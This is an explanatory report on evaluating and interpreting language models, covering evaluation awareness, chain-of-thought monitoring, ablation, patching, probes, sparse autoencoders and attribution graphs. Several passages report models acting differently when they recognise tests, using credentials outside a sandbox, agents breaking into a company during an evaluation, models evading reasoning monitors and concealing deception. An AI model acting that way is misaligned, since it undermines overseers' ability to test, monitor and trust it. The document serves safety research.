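### When test results stop applying

Each trial must also involve the same system. Suppose 30 successive versions of a self-revising system each pass 100 tests. The 3,000 tests together bound the average failure rate across those versions at 0.1%, but any one version could have a failure rate of about 3%. The tests give no bound for version 31. An investigator can apply the result to that version only with a separate reason to think that the latest revision didn't change the relevant behaviour.

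A system can also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the tests and never fails those. Only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − r) × n). The bound doubles if r is 50% and is 100 times larger if r is 99%. If r is 100%, no number of tests gives a bound.

Developers' reports suggest that r isn't negligible. Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to review transcripts of its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts, the investigator found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives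 little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The 43% can't be used directly as r, because the affected choices may have had nothing to do with failing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as seeing more signs of evaluation awareness in its newer model too.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even where the absolute rates were wrong.

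Comparing models on the same test can reveal a large difference in behaviour but may not show its cause. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a walled-off environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the earlier Mythos 5.1 in 21%. With 1,800 trials, the margin of error on a rate near 3% is about 0.8 percentage points, so the test can't rank Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Chance can't explain the fall from 21%, but some of it might have occurred because Mythos 5.2 recognised the test. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other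 recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, gives an observer a source of evidence between outputs and activations. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it a boon for AI safety researchers, but questions how faithfully it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The chain of thought can reveal an intention before the model acts, and a program can read far more of it than people can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running.

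Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

- The model must write its reasoning down, and need to do so for complex tasks.
- People must be able to read the text.
- The text must reflect the computation that produced the answer.
- The monitor must notice harmful behaviour in it.
- Reading it must catch more than watching the model's actions alone.

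Readability is the easiest to check. Davies and Bearman recommend scoring it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). One OpenAI report on a misbehaving agent includes plain-language versions beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

It is harder to establish that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. Writing may instead give the model room for extra computation that the words don't describe. The exact wording could also carry hidden content.

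Investigators can check for after-the-fact justification by choosing inputs. They add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes even though the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. To check for the other possibilities, they have to remove, change or reword steps in the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse. Watching can't replace these tests, for the same reason that it couldn't separate u from v. If the written reasoning and the hidden computation lead to the same answer every time, the record won't show which one the answer depended on.

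In late 2026, the leading developers reported that written reasoning was becoming a weaker source of evidence about their models. OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's tests also indicate that models of this class could evade monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions. According to Davies and Bearman, Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though Argon's reasoning is still legible and informative.

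Anthropic has a similar concern. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey and his colleagues expect that reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of the thinking happens internally, and they give this as a reason to work on monitoring activations directly.

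The causes are less certain than the trend. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes the hidden state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

Training may also be responsible. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes, including training against a monitor and accidentally letting the written reasoning affect a model's grades. Its own research adds badly specified rewards, which favour something other than what the designers wanted.

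Weaker monitoring makes the favourable results in OpenAI's overview harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's other tests. But the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's violations and 40% of another's, the second would receive half as many flags for the same conduct.

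## What do small, temporary changes reveal that watching cannot?

No recording can distinguish the four formulas for the matching units u and v, but an engineer can distinguish them by setting u to zero for one run.

Such a change leaves the weights as they were. But if the model learns from what it reads, the engineer has to reload the same saved weights before each run to keep the tests comparable.

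### Ablation, patching and steering

To ablate a component, an engineer runs the model up to that component, overwrites its activation, and lets the rest of the run continue. The change in the output is the component's effect on that input. The new value may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input (resample ablation). This choice matters. On (6, 1), the two neurons of the six-weight network have activations of 4 and 3, and the output is 12:

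| New value for the first neuron | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 6 | −6 |
| 3, its average over (2, 1), (4, 1) and (6, 1) | 10.5 | −1.5 |
| 2, its value on (2, 1) | 9 | −3 |

Setting the first neuron to zero gives the largest change here, but the neuron never falls to zero on these inputs, and the later parts of a large model may react oddly to a value they have never received. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) zeroed an attention head, one of several units that make up an attention block. In some cases this raised the score of the right next word, even though the head had been supporting that word.

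Activation patching uses a second input that differs from the first in some way the engineer cares about, perhaps because one produces a fault and the other doesn't. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the first input and record the output.
2. Run it on the second input and save the activations.
3. Run it on the first input again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the second run.

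Let a be the activation on the first input, a′ its value on the second, and m whatever the engineer is measuring about the output. Then:

effect = m(first input, with a′ in place of a) − m(first input)

The six-weight network gives 6.5 for (4, 1) and 12 for (6, 1), a gap of 5.5. Patching the second neuron alone from 1 to 3 raises the output from 6.5 to 10.5, an effect of 4. Patching the first alone from 3 to 4 raises the output from 6.5 to 8, an effect of 1.5. The second neuron therefore accounts for most of the gap. The two effects add up to 5.5 only because the output is a weighted sum of the neurons, and in a deeper network they usually won't. For a language model, m is often the difference between two logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens.

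Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state h, usually at every token the model writes:

new hidden state = h + αv

α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, B alone is stored as (−0.5, 0.87). Adding A's direction, (1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.87), which the network reads as 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Steering towards A has also halved B, so an engineer who saw the output change couldn't be sure whether the increase in A or the decrease in B caused it.

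### Estimating the effect of a patch from the gradient

Patching every activation separately takes one run for each. Each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons has its own activation at every token, so a 100-token text needs about 31 million runs. At a thousand runs a second, that takes eight and a half hours for one pair of inputs. The gradient provides an estimate for all of them together:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

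The last term is how fast m changes with a small change in a, calculated on the first input. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every activation. The backward pass and the two ordinary runs together take about as much computing as four ordinary runs.

For the second neuron in the example, the estimate is (3 − 1) × 2 = 4, which is exact because the output is linear in that neuron's value. The estimate is wrong when we patch one step earlier, before the network replaces negative values with zero. At that step, the second neuron's value is −1 on (2, 1) and 3 on (6, 1). Patching the 3 into the run on (2, 1) raises the output from 3 to 9, but the estimated change is zero because the neuron is off and a tiny change doesn't turn it on. Patching the −1 into the run on (6, 1) lowers the output by 6, but the estimate is a fall of 8.

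The estimate is therefore most useful for choosing which components to patch properly. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses this two-stage approach to study grammar. It ranks activations by their influence, as estimated by an attribution method, then patches the highest-ranked ones from a singular prompt into its plural counterpart and vice versa. A component whose influence is wrongly estimated as zero would never be patched.

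### Breaking a processor one transistor at a time

Even an exact measurement of an effect can be easy to misread. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of brain research on the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that engineers already understand completely. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the silicon and mapped the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, much as a neuroscientist might study three behaviours of one animal.

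They first recorded every transistor for ten simulated seconds of each game. The data looked remarkably like data from brains:

- Some transistors switched at rates that followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five that they examined had anything directly to do with brightness.
- Pairs of transistors were barely correlated, yet the chip as a whole was strongly coordinated.
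- Average activity in each region had rhythms resembling brain waves, which were by-products of the computation.
- A method that infers influence from which signals predict which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (both hold numbers the chip is working on). In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- Splitting the activity into six components recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

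The clock and the read-write signal are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording then damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game drew its first frame.

| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
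| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.

The experiment correctly shows that some of the 186 transistors are necessary for starting Donkey Kong on this chip. It doesn't show what they do, so it can't predict what will happen when the chip runs something else. Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call them "Donkey Kong transistors", because they carry out simple operations such as addition, which any program can use. Suppose that one of them helps to carry a 1 when the chip adds two binary numbers. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs that carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong will fail, but a fourth game might need it too. The result also depends on the kind of damage, since forcing a transistor on does no harm in a game that would have had it on whenever it mattered.

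Jonas and Kording think the damage would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The same problem affects language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that existing methods can merge separate mechanisms into one circuit when their examples include tasks that the model handles differently. It proposes grouping the examples by mechanism before looking for a circuit.

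The study divided neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented it at a workshop at MIT, some people said they had had the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains have spare circuits that can take over for damaged ones, and that they rewire themselves as they learn, while a chip keeps its software separate from its hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory largely accepted the criticism of current methods but still expected the right dataset to be useful. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute liked the paper's humility.

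Jonas and Kording had acknowledged many of these differences. They answer that brains also contain modules that switch their behaviour, and that there is little reason to trust a method on a brain if it fails on a much simpler machine.

Explaining a cash register means saying what it computes (addition), how (by adding digits and carrying), and with which parts. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) finds that AI interpretability research has concentrated on the parts.

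Most of the differences Sejnowski points out also distinguish a neural network from the chip. A network's program is in its weights, and a self-modifying network changes as it learns. Networks also often have spare circuits, which make it harder to interpret experiments that remove a part.

### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose an output is 1 if either of two units is on. When both are on, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so an engineer who tested components one at a time would conclude that neither unit matters. Removing both changes the output to 0.

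The obvious remedy is to test pairs, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs, and a backup for the backup would mean testing some 166 million sets of three. It is cheaper to work in the other direction as well, starting from a run in which both units are off and patching one of them back on:

| Test | Output if either unit is enough | Output if both are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with both on, turn one off | 1 | 0 |
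| Start with both on, turn both off | 0 | 0 |
| Start with both off, turn one on | 1 | 0 |
| Start with both off, turn both on | 1 | 1 |

Turning units off one at a time, with the rest on, finds pairs in which both units are necessary, and turning them on one at a time, with the rest off, finds pairs in which either is enough. Doing both takes 2,000 tests for 1,000 units and still misses more complicated arrangements. For example, if an output needs at least one of u and v, and also at least one of w and x, no single change in either direction affects it.

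An engineer who already knows the main components can remove them first and then look for parts that have become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three heads that do most of the name-copying, and eight backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model put a backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Ranking them by how much more their removal mattered once the three main heads were gone raised this to 94%. The method needs a few hundred tests per sentence, compared with 10,296 to test every pair of heads.

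### Compensation in language models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-weight model at Google DeepMind. The researchers gave the model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much it directly raised the score of the model's chosen word, and how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. For most layers, the fall was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. This model was trained without randomly switching parts off, a method that teaches some networks to cope with missing parts.

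Rushing and Nanda extended the finding in 2024 to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the output score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In tests on a million tokens, the repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the score.

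Some of this self-repair is arithmetic. A transformer divides its final hidden state by a number proportional to the state's length before it calculates the scores. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the first number measures support for the right word. Dividing by the length gives 0.6. If a head supplied 1 of the 3, removing it leaves (2, 4), which has length 4.47, and the support falls to 0.45. If the length had stayed at 5, the support would have fallen to 0.4. The division makes up about a quarter of the loss, although no other part of the model took over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

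*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) offers another explanation, in which no other component takes over the removed head's work. Suppose one head adds 5 to a score and a later head subtracts 60% of what the first adds, so together they add 2. Removing the first head also removes what the later one was subtracting, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5, which looks like 3 points of repair. In the Mary-and-John task, all seven heads that followed the paper's rule were already offsetting earlier contributions in this way in the intact model.

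*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads one at a time from a model with 410 million weights. As the removals continued, backup heads contributed more, and at the same time heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

An engineer tracing a fault needs to know whether a counterweight or a backup explains the small effect of an ablation, because a backup is a second source of the fault and will keep producing it after the engineer deals with the first. If the explanation is a counterweight, the ablated head may still be the only source.

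### Recovery partway through an answer

A model that writes its answer one token at a time can also compensate for a change later in the same answer. Lindsey's 2025 experiments suggested that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their activations. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. They got most of the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features. They set the steering strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

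In one case, researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024, towards the topic of body positions throughout its answer to a question about how to calculate a probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The second attempt scored 75 and included a stray reference to optics.

Recoveries like this are rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that drift back to the subject without one. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart.

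Much of the self-correction seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time. They also found that zeroing 26 features associated with self-correction cut restarts by a quarter when the model was steered. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%.

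An engineer who judges a steering direction by the first sentence of an answer may get a different result from one who reads to the end. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model's resistance to steering could protect it against tampering but could also undo steering that someone applied for safety.

### The right effect by the wrong route

A patch can also produce exactly the expected output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a three-neuron network in which h₁ and h₃ copy the input, h₂ is always zero, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃.

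| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, with all of h₁ and h₂ patched | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |

In the third row, an engineer patches only the direction (1, 1) in the space of h₁ and h₂. The two original runs differ by (4, 0) in that space, and the part of this difference along (1, 1) is (2, 2). Adding it changes the output to 5, just as if the input had been 5. This happens because the patch uses a real difference in h₁ to change h₂, which then changes the output. In normal use, h₁ has no connection to the output and h₂ never changes, so the engineer has not found where the network stores its answer, although the result makes it look that way.

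One way to catch this is to patch both neurons completely, which has no effect here, as the last row shows. Makelov and colleagues also recommend removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patching again. In this example, only h₂ remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

Something similar happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits their results on the Mary-and-John task. Patching one direction in an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%. Wu and colleagues had argued in a 2024 reply that such effects can still be meaningful. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the patch works through a false route. Checking that the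 patched activations are of a normal size isn't enough either, since *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that a patch can open a dormant path without making them unusually large.

A patch that stops a fault by a dormant route gives an engineer control over the output, but it doesn't locate the fault.

### Predicting the result of an edit

Patches take their values from another run. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues calculate these values from an equation instead, using a method called DISCOVER (*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, preprint, August 2026). The equation has to represent order as well as content. If it only added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, so it also has a vector for each position. It multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in the vector for that word's position, then adds up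 the results for all the words in the sentence. A final step converts this sum into a vector of the right size.

If a model's activations follow such an equation, an engineer can edit one piece of them. To change the list Q, M, Z into Q, M, U:

new activations = old activations − (Z in third place) + (U in third place)

McCoy and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to every layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. When they replaced the model's activations for the input with the values from the equations, its accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. They then tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each. On average, 90.3% of the edits had the expected effect on the model's answer.

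| Edit | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Change a number, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that the answer goes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
| Change which function a piece of code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in code | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" in the same way | 89.2% |

Replacing a word worked almost as well when the researchers edited only the activations at that word. Moving a word worked much less well unless they also edited the activations at the tokens after it, so GPT-OSS seems to spread information about structure more widely than information about individual words.

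An edit that moves an adjective might only be changing its place in the word order. To check, McCoy and colleagues paired edits that move an adjective the same distance but between different grammatical positions, then applied each edit to the other's sentence. Edits worked 94% to 100% of the time on their own sentences. Swapped edits worked 7% of the time or less in 12 of the 16 comparisons. In the other four, which all involved relative clauses such as "who the professor stops", they worked 38% to 61% of the time. Word order evidently explains part of the effect in those sentences.

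These edits are a harder test than most patches because the equation specifies in advance both what to change and what the new answer should be. But success doesn't rule out a dormant route, and the equation may contain distinctions that the model doesn't use. The method also takes a lot of computing, with the work on GPT-OSS using more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Its scope is narrow too, because the inputs followed templates whose possible positions the researchers had worked out themselves, and an engineer investigating an unexplained fault would rarely have such a list. Soulos and colleagues had a program work out the positions in 2020, but for much smaller networks.

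## How much can present methods read from a model's activations?

A patch tests a hypothesis about a particular activation, so the engineer needs a hypothesis first. Four kinds of method are meant to help the engineer form one by turning activations into something people can read. A probe scores an activation for one property, a sparse autoencoder lists its features, an attribution graph shows how features led to an answer, and some models can now describe an activation in a sentence.

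### Probes

A probe scores an activation vector for a property that its designer chose in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a three-neuron model whose average activations on text about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35). Suppose the average on other text is (0.2, 0, 0.35). The third neuron is just as active without cats, so the difference between the averages, w = (0.6, 0, 0), is a better direction for "cat" than the cat average. The dot product of w with the cat average is 0.48 and with the other average is 0.12, so the threshold can be set halfway between them, at 0.30. A new activation of (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) scores 0.42, so the probe classifies the text as being about cats.

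Many probes learn the direction w and an offset b from labelled examples instead:

probability that the property is present = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation vector. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model. Running the probe takes just one dot product per token, so a company could run it on every conversation.

Researchers test a probe on examples it wasn't trained on, preferably of a different kind. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple honest and dishonest statements and tested them on scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, they flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. But at 50 million transcripts a week, the low end of the estimate for Anthropic's platform, flagging 1% of the harmless ones would produce about half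 a million false alarms a week.

A powerful probe can also learn the answers during its own training instead of reading them from the activations. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed testing for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well on those, its score on the real labels is little evidence that the activations contain the answers. Passing the test shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it, as with the matching units u and v.

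### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder takes the same activation vector but needs no labels, and it returns the few active features from a large dictionary. Li, Guo and colleagues used autoencoders with about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 32 times the dimension of its hidden state.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder calculates a strength for each feature, replacing negative values with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises:

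loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation, x, and its reconstruction, x̂. It penalises the autoencoder for losing information. The second term penalises it for using many features, or strong ones, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

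The earlier example with three features in two dimensions shows why both terms are necessary. With A and B active, the network stores (0.5, 0.87). These are four ways to encode it when λ is 0.1, including one that uses an extra dictionary entry, D = (0.5, 0.87):

| Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
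| A = 2, B = 2, C = 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D = 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reconstruction error alone doesn't distinguish the last three. The penalty rules out the one with a spurious C, but it is lower for D, a single feature for "A and B together", than for the two features the network represented. A larger dictionary has more room for entries like D, so the features an engineer gets depend partly on the dictionary's size. The penalty also makes every strength too low. If only A is active, the lowest loss comes from a strength of 0.95 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this by fixing the number of active features.

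One way to test an autoencoder is to replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model performs. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. With the reconstructions substituted, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed a good deal of the information GPT-4 was using.

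A person or another model usually labels each feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the labels need a separate check. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also fire on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different random starting points, only about 30% of the features matched. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on models with random weights could get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of what the model learned.

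### Comparisons with simpler methods

By early 2025, several teams had compared sparse autoencoders with methods that need less compute on practical tasks, and the autoencoders usually did worse. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried 113 classification datasets, including ones with few examples or wrong labels, where a dictionary of ready-made features ought to help. The dictionary gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. In AxBench, a comparison by Wu, Arora and colleagues, the difference between two averages, as in the cat example, detected concepts better than autoencoder features did. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked best.

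Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when it tried to detect harmful requests. Ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature was clearly worse, and one that used several did well on familiar data but generalised less well. The team said it would put less work into autoencoders. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, co-written by Smith, Nanda and others, announced the team's broader move away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now picks problems that matter directly for making AI go well and measures its progress on them.

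In the first of two main replies, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. A feature that fires on a topic may have little effect on what the model writes about it, and choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times better. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) states the other reply in its title. All the comparisons above give the competing methods the concept to look for, which removes the autoencoder's main advantage. This is a fair point for debugging, where the engineer often doesn't know what the fault is. Once the autoencoder has suggested a cause, though, the results favour training a probe to watch for it.

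### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't explain how they produced an answer. An attribution graph takes in one prompt and returns a diagram whose arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It has four main steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a small number of active features.
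2. Run the prompt through the model. Fix the attention patterns and the scaling of the hidden state at the values they took, and add a correction wherever the transcoder is wrong.
3. Multiply each feature's strength by the fixed weight that connects it to each later feature. This gives the size of each arrow.
4. Remove the arrows that contribute little, and group features with similar meanings.

Fixing those values turns a complicated calculation into a sum. The six-weight network works the same way once it is clear which neurons are on. For (6, 1), the output of 12 breaks down as follows:

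| Path | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| x₁, through the first neuron | 4.5 |
| x₂, through the first neuron | 1.5 |
| x₁, through the second neuron | 12 |
| x₂, through the second neuron | −6 |

On (2, 1), the second neuron is off, so the graph leaves it out and doesn't show that x₂ keeps it off. Similarly, a graph of a fault may include the features that produced a harmful answer but leave out the one that should have blocked it. Since the method fixes the attention patterns, it also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another.

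Researchers check the graph by changing features in the original model. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller model, the transcoders without corrections predicted the same next word as the original model about half the time. A graph can therefore contain large arrows from corrections that no one knows how to interpret.

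### Models that describe activations

The newest of the four methods trains a language model to read activations directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use an explainer model to describe the model under study, which they call the target. The explainer receives a vector from the target where it would normally receive a word, then answers a question such as what kind of text activates that direction.

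Li and colleagues trained explainers on reference answers taken from existing methods. For features, these were labels from a public collection. They trained other explainers to predict how the target's answer would change if someone patched an activation or deleted some words from the input. Training uses the usual language-model objective, which raises the probability of each word in the reference answer. It changes only the explainer's weights, so even an explainer that starts as a copy of the target ends up slightly different from it.

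The explainer described features it had not seen in training, and another model graded each description against the reference label. Whole activations had no reference labels, so a simulator used each description to predict where the activation's direction would be active. The score for whole activations is the correlation between the predicted and real patterns, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Match to the feature's label | Prediction from a description of a whole activation |
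| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained copy of the target, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained copy of the target, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations. "Privileged" is a little strong, because the previous version of Llama did as well as the target's own copy. The explainer's advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's. This is still useful, because a company could choose a close relative of a model to explain it instead of a larger model from elsewhere. The trained copy also needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the method that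 borrows the nearest label.

An explainer learns its sources' mistakes along with their correct answers. The reference labels for features scored only 43.3 on the simulator test, a correlation of about 0.43, so they explain roughly 19% of the variation in when a feature fires. Explainers scored slightly higher but also leave most of the variation unexplained. Readers may miss this more easily in an explainer's fluent sentences than in a bare list of features.

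### The J-space

Instead of training another model to describe an activation, researchers can use the model's own output vocabulary. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues), which asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Its method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each number in one vector changes when each number in another does. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated this average over a thousand text samples:

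J = average of ∂(final hidden state, at this or a later token) / ∂(hidden state at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J estimates its effect on the final hidden state. The model's usual last step then converts the result to a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Averaging over many texts separates what the activation generally makes the model likely to output from its effect in one context. The logit lens, an older method, skips the multiplication by J. It gives similar readouts in late layers but much poorer ones in earlier layers.

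The readouts can include words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In other examples, it showed that a model had detected a bug in some code and a prompt injection, text planted to hijack the model, in search results.

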